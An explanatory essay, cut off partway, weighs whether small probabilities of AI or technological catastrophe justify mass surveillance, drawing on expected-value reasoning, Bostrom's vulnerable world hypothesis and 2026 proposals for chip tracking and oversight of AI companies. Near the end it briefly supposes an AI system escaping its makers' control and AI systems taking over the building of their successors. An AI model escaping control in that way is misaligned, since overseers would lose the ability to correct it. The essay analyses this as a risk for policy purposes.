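# Can a small probability of catastrophe justify mass surveillance?

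## What is the argument, and what does it assume?

Mass surveillance is the monitoring of whole populations without individual suspicion. Governments have mostly defended it on grounds of national security. A more general defence is that if some invention could kill billions of people, even a small chance of that outcome might outweigh the privacy and liberty lost to universal monitoring. The best-known version is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, according to which continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless policing or global governance becomes far stronger. In 2026, the invention people usually had in mind was artificial intelligence (AI).

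In September of that year, the probabilities became front-page news. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, both leading AI companies, resigned and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (whether AI systems will keep to human intentions as they grow more capable), agreed with him and put the chance above 10% within ten years. A companion piece, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), compared his figure with older ones: 10% to 20% from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, up to 20% from Elon Musk, and 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hubinger and Hinton were talking about human extinction, while Amodei meant that things would go "really,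 really badly", which is vaguer. Hubinger was also speaking for himself, not for Anthropic, and he called the risk from present models low, a qualification that Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* included.

A catastrophe with a probability of around 10% seems to justify drastic action. Axios observed that almost nobody would accept such odds from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. About 8.3 billion people are alive, so a 10% chance of everyone dying corresponds to 830 million expected deaths, roughly ten times the toll of the Second World War. Nearly any sacrifice made to prevent it looks small by comparison.

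But the comparison with a plane only supports grounding the plane. Justifying the monitoring of everybody who might one day build one takes further premises, which the people who raised the alarm mostly did not supply. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. More than half of the AI researchers in a survey covered by *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Amodei, whose 25% is among the higher figures above, wants governments to treat mass surveillance by AI as a "bright red line", according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns Superintelligent AI Could Fuel a 'Totalitarian Nightmare'*. So a person can believe the danger is very large and still reject mass surveillance as the remedy.

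### Existential risk, p(doom) and expected value

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large loss of life or social collapse that falls short of this. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, explained the difference in a lecture that the Australian Treasury published as *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026). Economists often measure social welfare by adding up people's well-being over all future time, with later years discounted. Leigh multiplies each moment in that sum by a survival term, which equals 1 while humanity exists and 0 afterwards. A war or a depression lowers well-being for some years before it recovers. Extinction sets the survival term to 0 permanently, so all later moments add nothing to the sum.

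A tyranny that nobody could ever reverse, which the literature calls lock-in, would count as an existential catastrophe under the definition above, even if nobody died. The political philosopher Chris Bertram does not know how real the threat to human survival is, but in *Into the darkness?* (2026) he fears that AI will become an instrument of endless tyranny even if humanity survives. Such a tyranny would presumably rely on mass surveillance, so both adopting surveillance and rejecting it can carry existential risks.

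Some sceptics think talk of extinction distracts from more plausible disasters. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* cites a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which ruled out nuclear war as a route to extinction because there are too few usable warheads, though such a war might kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people. The political analyst Ian Bremmer, writing for GZERO Media, likewise expects crises that kill people but do not end civilisation. This lowers the stakes but does not change the structure of the argument, since a 1% chance of a billion deaths still amounts to ten million expected deaths.

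P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. People attach different deadlines and conditions to it, so one person's 10% may not contradict another's 5%. Hubinger's figure covers ten years. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* gives 5% as the median answer in a 2023 survey of AI experts. That answer covers a hundred years, includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and assumes that somebody builds superintelligence. The overall risk from superintelligence also depends on how likely it is to be built. Someone who thinks it has a 50% chance of arriving, and a 20% chance of ending in disaster if it does, puts the overall risk at 10%.

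Expected value is the sum, over possible outcomes, of each outcome's value times its probability. For example, Leigh puts the chance of a house fire at about 1 in 300 a year. If a fire would destroy a house worth $600,000, the expected loss is $600,000 ÷ 300, or $2,000 a year. An insurer has to charge more than that to stay in business, say $2,400, and householders pay it because losing the house would ruin them, while losing the extra $400 would not. Economists account for this by using utility, a measure of how much an outcome matters to a person, instead of money. If a sprinkler system halves the chance of fire, the risk falls by 1 in 600, from 1 in 300 to 1 in 600, and the sprinkler is worth up to $1,000 a year on these figures. Its value depends on how much it reduces the risk, not on how large the danger is. Surveillance is more like the sprinkler than the insurance policy, because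 no one could be compensated after an extinction.

### Monitoring people and monitoring machines

Much of the disagreement over surveillance and AI comes from confusing different measures. The clearest modern example of mass surveillance is the American court order that Edward Snowden's leaks exposed in 2013. Cato Unbound's *Snowden* (2014) recounts that the order required Verizon to hand over "all call detail records" continuously, including those for local calls within the United States. Targeted surveillance, by contrast, monitors a person or group the authorities already have a specific reason to suspect, usually under a warrant that names them.

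Compute monitoring means tracking AI chips, data centres and large training runs. Few organisations own such expensive machines, and most people would never come into contact with the monitoring. However, the distinction between compute monitoring and mass surveillance is not perfectly clear. When a group of researchers proposed a worldwide compute monitoring scheme in 2024, the investor Peter Thiel derided it as a blueprint for totalitarianism that could end in the monitoring of every keystroke. New Humanist says this sounds hyperbolic but adds that the researchers' own report warned of infringed civil liberties and entrenched authoritarian regimes.

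If compute monitoring and targeted surveillance could achieve most of the available risk reduction, advocates of mass surveillance have to justify it by what it would add to them.

### The argument as an inequality

Put compactly, the argument holds that a government may adopt a measure if

> risk reduction × loss averted > costs, liberty included + (probability that the measure causes a disaster of its own × loss in that disaster)

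Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a surveillance programme would lower the chance of extinction from 10% to 9.9%. The risk reduction is one in a thousand and the loss averted is 8.3 billion lives, so the left side comes to 8.3 million expected lives. Suppose also that the programme has a 1 in 2,000 chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, and that such a tyranny would be half as bad as extinction. That subtracts the equivalent of about 2.1 million lives, leaving 6.2 million to weigh against the money spent and the freedom lost. If the chance of tyranny is instead 1 in 500, and the original 10% risk of extinction is unchanged, the harm from tyranny exactly cancels the benefit, leaving nothing to justify the money and freedom.

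Risk reduction is the amount by which the measure lowers the probability of catastrophe. People dispute whether anybody can know the probabilities it depends on. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but said in the same interview that nobody knows how to estimate it. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects more strongly that a scientific claim has to be open to disproof. People also dispute whether the measure works. A 10% danger that surveillance cannot affect adds nothing to the left side, even if the 10% estimate is well founded.

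The size of the loss averted depends on whether people who do not yet exist are counted and on how steeply the future is discounted. Leigh points out that at a discount rate of 5% a year, one life today outweighs eight billion lives five hundred years from now. With a rate near zero and a long future, the loss becomes so large that it outweighs everything else, even after being multiplied by a minute probability. The dispute over fanaticism is about whether multiplication is still the right procedure in such cases. Fanaticism is the view that even a tiny chance of a large enough gain or loss can outweigh any certain modest one.

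Mass surveillance requires money and enforcement, and it restricts liberty. Growiec and Prettner (2025), two economists who modelled the welfare effects of advanced AI, found that even low-probability catastrophes justify large investments in AI safety. That result does not by itself justify coercion, because spending on research does not put anyone under observation. The loss of liberty is harder to value than the money. In *Beyond Cheneyism and Snowdenism*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes two camps that appeal to precaution, one against attacks and the other against the loss of privacy, and says each considers only some of the risks. He prefers cost-benefit analysis, but concedes that in national security both the costs and the benefits are often hard to specify. One of his remedies is breakeven analysis, which calculates how large a measure's benefit would have to be to justify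 it. For example, if a society judged the burden of surveillance to be as bad as a million deaths, the programme would have to lower the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 8,300, and people could then debate whether a reduction of that size is credible.

The last term covers disasters that the measure itself might cause, especially tyranny. Advocates of drastic action sometimes leave it out, which amounts to setting the probability of those disasters at zero.

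Such a calculation may not settle the matter. If a right limits what a state may do to people even for good ends, a larger expected benefit does not remove that limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists incommensurable goods, which resist measurement on a common scale, among the main challenges to expected utility theory, along with unbounded value, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion. Some campaigners against superintelligence may refuse to calculate, as defenders of liberty do. New Humanist suggests that preventing superintelligence has become for them what psychologists call a sacred value, a commitment that overrides any weighing of costs.

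### How small is "small"?

People who argue about small probabilities of catastrophe may have in mind probabilities that differ by a factor of a hundred trillion. The table shows the left side of the inequality for several probabilities, generously assuming that a measure removes the whole risk. The last column uses a very high estimate that Leigh mentions, a billion billion future people for each of the roughly 100 billion who have lived so far.

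| Probability of extinction removed | Expected lives saved, people now alive | Expected lives saved, future people included |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 830 million | 10²⁸ |
| 1% | 83 million | 10²⁷ |
| One in a million | 8,300 | 10²³ |
| One in a quadrillion | 0.000008 | 100 trillion |

If the probability of catastrophe is between 1% and 10%, the case for some kind of action needs no unusual assumptions. Nobody treats a one-in-twenty chance of death as zero, and the case does not depend on counting future generations. The relevant objections at these probabilities are about evidence, effectiveness, side effects and rights.

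At a probability of around one in a million, the verdict starts to depend on whether future people are counted. If only people alive today are counted, the expected benefit is 8,300 lives saved, which would justify a good deal of public spending but is a weak reason for watching eight billion people. If future people are included, the expected number of lives saved is enormous again.

At probabilities below one in a quadrillion, the argument depends almost entirely on the value of an imagined future, and the interests of living people barely matter. Doubts about multiplying probabilities by stakes are strongest here. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, the philosopher Bradley Monton argues that we should treat very small probabilities as zero whatever the stakes, a policy called probability discounting.

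Objections to one of these levels often don't apply to the others. "We cannot run society on tiny probabilities" is a fair reply to someone who invokes one in a quadrillion, but not to Hubinger. Even a risk as large as 10% doesn't settle the argument, because the inequality uses the amount by which surveillance reduces the risk, not the risk itself. If the danger is 10% but mass surveillance has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting it, the relevant number is one in a million.

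### Risk and uncertainty

All of this treats the probabilities as given. Since Frank Knight in 1921, economists have distinguished risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where there is no basis for calculating them. House fires are a risk in this sense, because insurers have records of many houses and soon find out if they misjudge the rate. There is no such record for extinction by AI. The usual way to test a forecaster is to define the event, set a deadline and wait, but the columnist Tim Harford notes that this is "not wholly satisfactory" when the event is the death of everyone.

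One can still assign a probability to an uncertain event. Hubinger's 10% expresses how confident he is. It may be well informed, but it is not as well founded as the insurer's 1 in 300, and another informed person could say 1% without making any identifiable mistake. If the measure removes the same fraction of the risk in both cases, the left side of the inequality is ten times larger at 10% than at 1%.

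Leigh concludes from this that when the downside is terminal, uncertainty is a reason to put more weight on prevention, because there will be no chance to learn from failure and try again. That seems right for research and safeguards. The argument is much less decisive for mass surveillance, because nobody has reliable odds for permanent tyranny either, and a society that had locked itself into one could not try again.

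## How does Bostrom get from dangerous inventions to universal surveillance?

The fullest case for universal surveillance is Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which has little to do with AI. Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is a possible idea or invention. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care. Nobody can put a drawn ball back, because people cannot un-invent things.

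Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history he calls "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard, annoyed to read that Lord Rutherford had dismissed useful atomic energy as "moonshine", went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Turning that idea into a bomb took several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass had been enough.

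Szilard would want to keep the discovery secret, but he could not persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If he convinced the American government to ban nuclear physics, the physicists who lost their jobs would wonder why, some would work it out, and scientists abroad would make the discovery themselves. The government could not confiscate all the ingredients, because no society can do without metal and bits of glass would lie around for decades. In Bostrom's optimistic scenario, governments turn to harsh punishments for possession, paid informants, police raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring after the first few cities are destroyed. In his pessimistic scenario, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

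The real history was luckier than it may seem. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) calculated that the electricity equivalent to a one-kilotonne explosion would cost about $50,000. So bombs are expensive because their material is hard to make, not because of the energy in them. Nobody in 1933 could have known that the material would be hard to make.

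### What the hypothesis claims

The vulnerable world hypothesis does not hold that civilisation is doomed. The devastation it predicts is extremely likely only while the world remains in what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He means the present world order, which he defines by three features:

- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from breaking the law, even where more than 99% of the population strongly oppose the act.
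- No dependable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. With 8.3 billion people alive, 15% is about 1.25 billion deaths. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu. He set the threshold there because he thinks even people highly suspicious of government surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region. Since the threshold marks a catastrophic risk rather than an existential one, his argument does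 not depend on counting future generations.

Bostrom regards it as an open question whether the hypothesis is true, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### Which dangers could surveillance stop?

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by what would cause the destruction. Watching individuals is the main remedy only for what he calls Type-1 vulnerabilities, the easy-nukes kind, in which a technology lets individuals or small groups cause mass destruction. Such a technology need not be both simple and enormously destructive. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could make a pathogen in that year that kills billions from a single release, somebody would probably succeed within a few years.

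In a "safe first strike" (Type-2a), powerful actors, usually states, have an incentive to use a weapon that could devastate civilisation. If each superpower had been able to destroy the other's missiles by attacking first, fear alone might have started a nuclear war. Bostrom doubts that monitoring citizens would help much in this case. It might even do harm, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states with strong control over their populations.

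"Worse global warming" (Type-2b) is a case in which very many people each do slight damage that adds up to devastation. Governments can usually penalise polluters afterwards, and it does not matter if a few escape. Finally, "surprising strangelets" (Type-0) is an accident in which a physics experiment that everyone reasonably thought safe turns the planet into an exotic form of matter. Police could not prevent such an accident by looking for plotters. Scientists do make smaller mistakes of this sort. In 1954 American researchers expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15.

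The main remedy for arms races and global pollution is stronger global governance, an authority that can make states cooperate. Easy nukes may need it too, because a single country that declined to watch its citizens could endanger all the others. Bostrom writes that if one malicious person could start a pandemic that killed billions, such a country would be a "delinquent member of the international community", even if it had refused out of respect for a constitutional right to privacy.

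### Why everybody?

Bostrom arrives at universal surveillance by rejecting the alternatives as general solutions. Stopping all invention would be so harmful that he counts it as an existential catastrophe in its own right. Differential technological development, his term for slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, delays the danger but fails where protection is much harder than attack. Deterrence does not work on people who are willing to die.

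Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual, the group of people who want destruction, might cut the easy-nukes risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a new weapon would require. He thinks more than one person in a million may belong to the residual, and one in a million of today's population is 8,300 people. He also suggests that a new weapon might let each attacker kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion, or everyone, with roughly equal probability. The table combines these figures, assuming that all 8,300 try and that their victims do not overlap.

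| Deaths per attacker | Successful attackers needed to kill 15% of humanity | Share of the 8,300 that police must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,245 | 85% |
| 10 million | 125 | 98.5% |
| 100 million | 13 | 99.86% |
| 1 billion | 2 | 99.99% |
| Everyone | 1 | 100% |

Stopping half of the attackers would leave 4,150, enough for devastation in every row, and stopping 99% would leave 83, still enough in all but the first two. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why Bostrom asks for policing of "extremely high reliability". Targeted surveillance cannot be that reliable, because the police would have to find nearly every plotter, including people they had no prior reason to suspect.

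Bostrom favours narrower measures for particular dangers and suggests starting with them. Laboratories could run background checks and track key materials. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need to own the machines. But he objects that each of these measures covers only some of the inventions that could be catastrophic. Anyone who is content to guard against the few most likely ones has much less reason to accept universal surveillance.

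### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom sketches what intensive surveillance could look like. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies what the wearer is doing and which objects are nearby. When the software detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone.

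People may take the tag off only where other sensors can replace it, which includes most buildings and vehicles. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until they are needed for an investigation. Software and human supervisors also check the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name to remind readers of the other uses such a system might have.

Bostrom calculates that if the cost of the Panopticon fell to around $140 per person a year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global output. At that price, covering 8.3 billion people would cost about $1.16 trillion a year. He thinks that if the system worked as intended, it would plausibly pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime. The $140 is a hypothetical price, not an estimate of what the system would cost today.

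Frightened governments without such a system might resort to cruder measures, such as preemptively imprisoning anyone when some set of unreliable indicators suggested a chance above 1% that the person would try to destroy a city. Bostrom expects that after the ruin of a few great cities, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The two standards are nearly the same, since a hundred prisoners who each have a 1% chance of being plotters will on average include one plotter and 99 innocent people. This assumes that the 1% is accurate, which is doubtful if the indicators are unreliable, and when plotters are very rare, even good tests produce mostly false alarms.

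Here Bostrom is predicting what people would support, not recommending it. He also mentions a milder alternative in which only people on a long watch list would have to wear the tags.

### From probability to policy

Bostrom says that the protection surveillance and global governance would offer is a considerable reason to bring them about, and that the strength of this reason is "roughly proportional" to the probability that the hypothesis is true. This step relies on expected value. Someone who thinks the hypothesis is 40% likely has about four times as strong a reason to support surveillance as someone who thinks it is 10% likely, and even a tiny probability provides some reason.

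The harms of surveillance do not shrink with the probability of a black ball as the benefits do, because everyone has to wear the tags whether or not the urn contains one. There must therefore be some probability below which surveillance does more harm than good, and Bostrom does not say what it is.

The probability that the hypothesis is true is also much larger than the risk reduction that surveillance could offer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, there is a 50% chance that the first black ball is of the easy-nukes kind, and a 50% chance that surveillance would then prevent the devastation. The hypothesis sets no date, so suppose that the black ball is equally likely to turn up at any time in the next 500 years. The chance that it appears within the next 20 is then 4%. Running the Panopticon for those 20 years reduces the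 risk of devastation by

> 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.005

or half a percentage point, a hundredth of the original 50%. That still corresponds to about 6 million expected lives, so the argument does not collapse. But the result depends heavily on three numbers that Bostrom does not supply.

Someone who ignores tiny probabilities on principle could still accept Bostrom's argument, so it is not fanatical. If it is unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, its probability must be far above one in a million, and the stakes he considers are about a billion lives, not trillions.

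### Why build it before the danger appears?

Bostrom argues that waiting to build the surveillance system until a black ball comes into view may be too late. He imagines that a leading laboratory publishes a result and a week later a blogger explains how anyone could use it for mass destruction. The authorities might have days or only hours to respond, while a reliable Panopticon would take many years to build, not counting the time needed to win political support. Long warning does not guarantee action either. All sides in the Cold War accepted that nuclear annihilation was possible, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

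One compromise is to build the system in advance but use only a small part of its capacity. Bostrom admits that this would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". He quotes Julian Sanchez, an American writer on privacy, who warned that such a system would be hard to dismantle and too powerful a tool in the wrong hands. Bostrom hopes that technical safeguards could divide control among several independent parties. He also suggests that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a worse one begun in a panic. Even a net increase in the risk of totalitarianism, he suggests, could be worth accepting.

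His own example exposes a weakness in the standby version. Somebody would still have to notice the blogger's post, understand it and activate the system within hours. If the system watches closely enough to catch the post, it is not really on standby. Activating it that quickly would also require everyone to have a tag and buildings to have sensors already, so people's privacy would depend on the restraint of whoever could activate the system. The timing argument would also apply indefinitely, because an unseen danger could always be a week away.

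### What Bostrom does not claim

Bostrom concludes only that there is a pro tanto reason to strengthen surveillance, preventive policing and global governance, which is a weaker claim than his imagery suggests. A pro tanto reason counts in favour of something but can be outweighed by other considerations, and Bostrom gives no overall verdict. He mentions that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make people blandly conventional, but he says little about such drawbacks because he thinks they are already well known.

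Some critics have nonetheless treated the Panopticon as Bostrom's proposal. Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, defends him against such misunderstandings and reads him as matching the severity of the measures to the size of the threat. The confusion is understandable, though, because Bostrom writes in his paper's summary that a general capacity to deal with dangerous inventions "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance".

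### How many people want mass destruction?

Bostrom argues that an apocalyptic residual exists because, among billions of people, some will do almost anything. He points out that al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons. One objection is that he lumps together very different people. Many terrorists use violence to obtain something, so governments can sometimes bargain with them. Far fewer people want to end civilisation for its own sake, and they also need the skill and materials to do it.

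It is also unclear whether individuals are becoming more dangerous. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a response to an early version of Bostrom's argument, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) quotes two people who doubt that they are. The technology writer Kevin Kelly claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone living 200 or 2,000 years earlier. Anders Sandberg, a researcher whom Bostrom thanks in his paper, examined an index of weapon lethality, which rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small groups can do.

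These findings count against a steady drift towards easy nukes, but they are weaker evidence against the sudden jump that Bostrom fears. Earlier weapons gave little hint of the atomic bomb. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the American armed forces and an expert in explosives, insisted that the bomb would never go off. Bostrom does not discuss the figures from Kelly and Sandberg in the version of the paper he published a year after Hanson's post.

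Ćirković objects that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed group, and that a surveillance state might enlarge it by radicalising people through totalitarian rule. He calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect", after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who suffers in China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth.

The mechanism is plausible, but Ćirković illustrates it with fiction and does not estimate how large the effect would be. If the Panopticon stopped 99% of attackers, the number of attackers would have to grow a hundredfold before as many got through as without it. A system that stopped only half would lose its benefit if the number of attackers doubled.

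### Can defence keep up, and is the urn a fair model?

Vaccines and protective masks could blunt a pathogen, and stronger buildings could limit the damage from bombs, so surveillance is not the only possible response to a weapon that is easy to make. Some opponents of Bostrom's argument therefore want faster technological progress, so that these defenses arrive sooner. But defenses also have to be distributed after they are discovered, and a vaccine has to reach billions of people even though an attacker has to release a pathogen only once.

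Bostrom agrees that affordable protection removes a vulnerability. A pathogen that masks or vaccines could adequately protect against would not be a black ball by his definition. That definition makes surveillance look unavoidable in the cases he describes, but it cannot show that any real technology will ever fit it. Nuclear weapons do not fit it. Nielsen recounts that Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, thought a crude bomb would be alarmingly simple to make for anyone who had the plutonium. The main obstacle is that plutonium is hard to produce and governments control its distribution, so monitoring a material has provided much of the protection that Bostrom seeks from monitoring people.

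The urn metaphor can mislead because inventions are not independent draws. If they were, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being black, the chance of at least one black ball would be 63% after a thousand draws and over 99% after five thousand, so disaster would seem only a matter of time. In reality, a century of medical progress has made some pandemics less dangerous, which amounts to lightening the colour of balls still in the urn. Bostrom recognises the problem and modifies the metaphor, for example by giving the balls textures that hint at their colour, so people can avoid the worst ones.

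Ćirković wants to go further and map the urn's contents in advance. A good mechanic, he argues, can repair a car without knowing every part because she knows roughly how the parts fit together. Researchers could similarly chart which technologies lead to which others, then steer away from the dangerous branches. This is sensible for broad areas of research, but a detailed map would be risky because it would also show attackers where to look. Nielsen warns that merely knowing that a simple route to mass destruction exists may be almost enough to bring it about, and that scientists find such puzzles seductive.

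Nielsen calls the rival view the "Friendly World Hypothesis". It holds that technology is extremely unlikely ever to make the end of civilisation near-inevitable, even if the world stays as loosely governed as it is now. He implicitly believed this for most of his life. He now takes Bostrom's hypothesis seriously, but treats the two as ends of a range with many positions in between. Hanson worries about the remedy, because he thinks existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly. He cites policymakers' poor response to warnings about nanotechnology. If he is right, governments might misuse a surveillance system even in a world that needed one.

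### Does the argument apply to AI?

Nielsen thinks it is a mistake to approach the hypothesis mainly through the risk from superintelligence. AI's most prominent role in Bostrom's paper is as the software used to monitor everyone. How far the argument applies to dangers from AI depends on who or what would cause the harm.

A company or state racing its rivals is closest to the safe-first-strike case. In a note, Bostrom describes a leading developer that must either launch its AI before it is safe or give up its lead to a rival willing to take greater risks. Making everyone wear a camera would not change that choice, because the developer is not hiding from the police and may have its government's support. Bostrom's remedy for dangerous races is an authority that can bind all the competitors, with inspections where necessary.

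If an AI system escaped its makers' control after they had gone ahead believing it was safe, the case would be more like the physics accident, because there would be no human plotter to find. Surveillance could help enforce a ban on the dangerous experiment, but only after somebody had recognised the danger. The Panopticon would also rely on AI to interpret its recordings, so a failure of control could affect the surveillance system itself.

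Bostrom's argument applies directly if AI enables individuals to cause mass destruction, for example by helping an amateur design a pathogen. Even then, the authorities might do better to monitor laboratories and DNA suppliers. The argument would also apply if people could build or run a catastrophically dangerous AI system on ordinary computers. But as long as the most advanced systems need large data centres, monitoring computing power is a narrower option than monitoring everyone.

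## How much surveillance do proposals to limit AI call for?

None of the best-known proposals to limit AI would put whole populations under surveillance. Most would have outsiders monitor companies, data centres or chips. The most demanding would also have governments keep track of AI researchers, perhaps tens of thousands of people. Monitoring could spread, however, because training an AI system of a given ability takes less hardware every year. Within a decade, a limit that now affects a few companies could affect anyone with a powerful computer.

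### Watching companies and their customers

The mildest proposal would monitor only the staff of companies that build the most advanced AI systems, and only at work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asks each company to give independent evaluators lasting access like that of its employees. The evaluators would report incidents, check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks.

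Amodei committed Anthropic to this in September 2026. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Two months later, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with evaluators. The blogger thezvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not granted the full access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to protect.

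Governments could also require companies to report what they build. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would make developers of the most advanced models test them, publish a summary of the results and explain how they assess catastrophic risks. California and New York already require this by law. Anthropic's proposal would add a duty to report regularly on a developer's overall risks. A draft treaty described below includes a stricter rule that developers report large training runs before starting them.

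Governments could also check cloud providers, which rent out computing power. Some Chinese companies avoid American export controls by renting time on Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill, would let the US Commerce Department regulate such rentals, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains. Enforcing it would presumably require providers to find out who their customers are and perhaps what they are doing. The bill was still a proposal in late 2026. It would affect businesses that rent a great deal of computing power, though a badly drafted rule could reach small customers too.

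### Tracking chips

The Chip Security Act was the monitoring measure closest to becoming American law in late 2026. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China, and it had little to do with extinction. The original text gave the government 180 days to require location verification on such chips before export, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*.

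Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) lists several ways to track chips, including inspections of the buildings that house them, sworn statements from companies, and signals that a chip sends when it connects to a network. In March 2026 the semiconductor industry's trade association called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply but never put it in writing. Nvidia has since announced that it will require some foreign cloud providers to use its tracking technology.

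Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed by early December to include the act in the annual defence bill, along with two other measures on chip exports. Congress had not yet passed the package, although it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three measures, wants any chip that leaves the country "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to", which is far less intrusive than the tags Bostrom imagined people wearing around their necks.

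Under the act, the government could find a smuggled chip but not switch it off. Foster plans to go further with a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced processors. Each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting, so the government would have a say in who may use a chip as well as knowing where it is.

### Preparing to slow down

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that they wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The letter said the world currently "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do this. Fortune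 (2026) called the letter careful and slightly vague. The signatories did not ask for a pause or specify whom the new tools should monitor.

Any agreement between rivals to slow down would need some way to catch cheating, such as inspections. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends in a report that cites the letter that the United States use its talks with China to prepare verification measures. Amodei first wants companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. His plan ends with coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments, and he warns that checking compliance would be hard.

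Amodei's proposals for limiting AI don't require anyone to watch the public. The laws he outlined in November would combine testing and evaluators with speed limits, to prevent AI systems from taking over the whole process of building their successors. He calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Even so, President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal because he feared losing the American lead to China, GZERO Media reported. By November the United States and China had taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline relies on each government to report its own incidents, so it falls far short of letting foreign inspectors into data centres.

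### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

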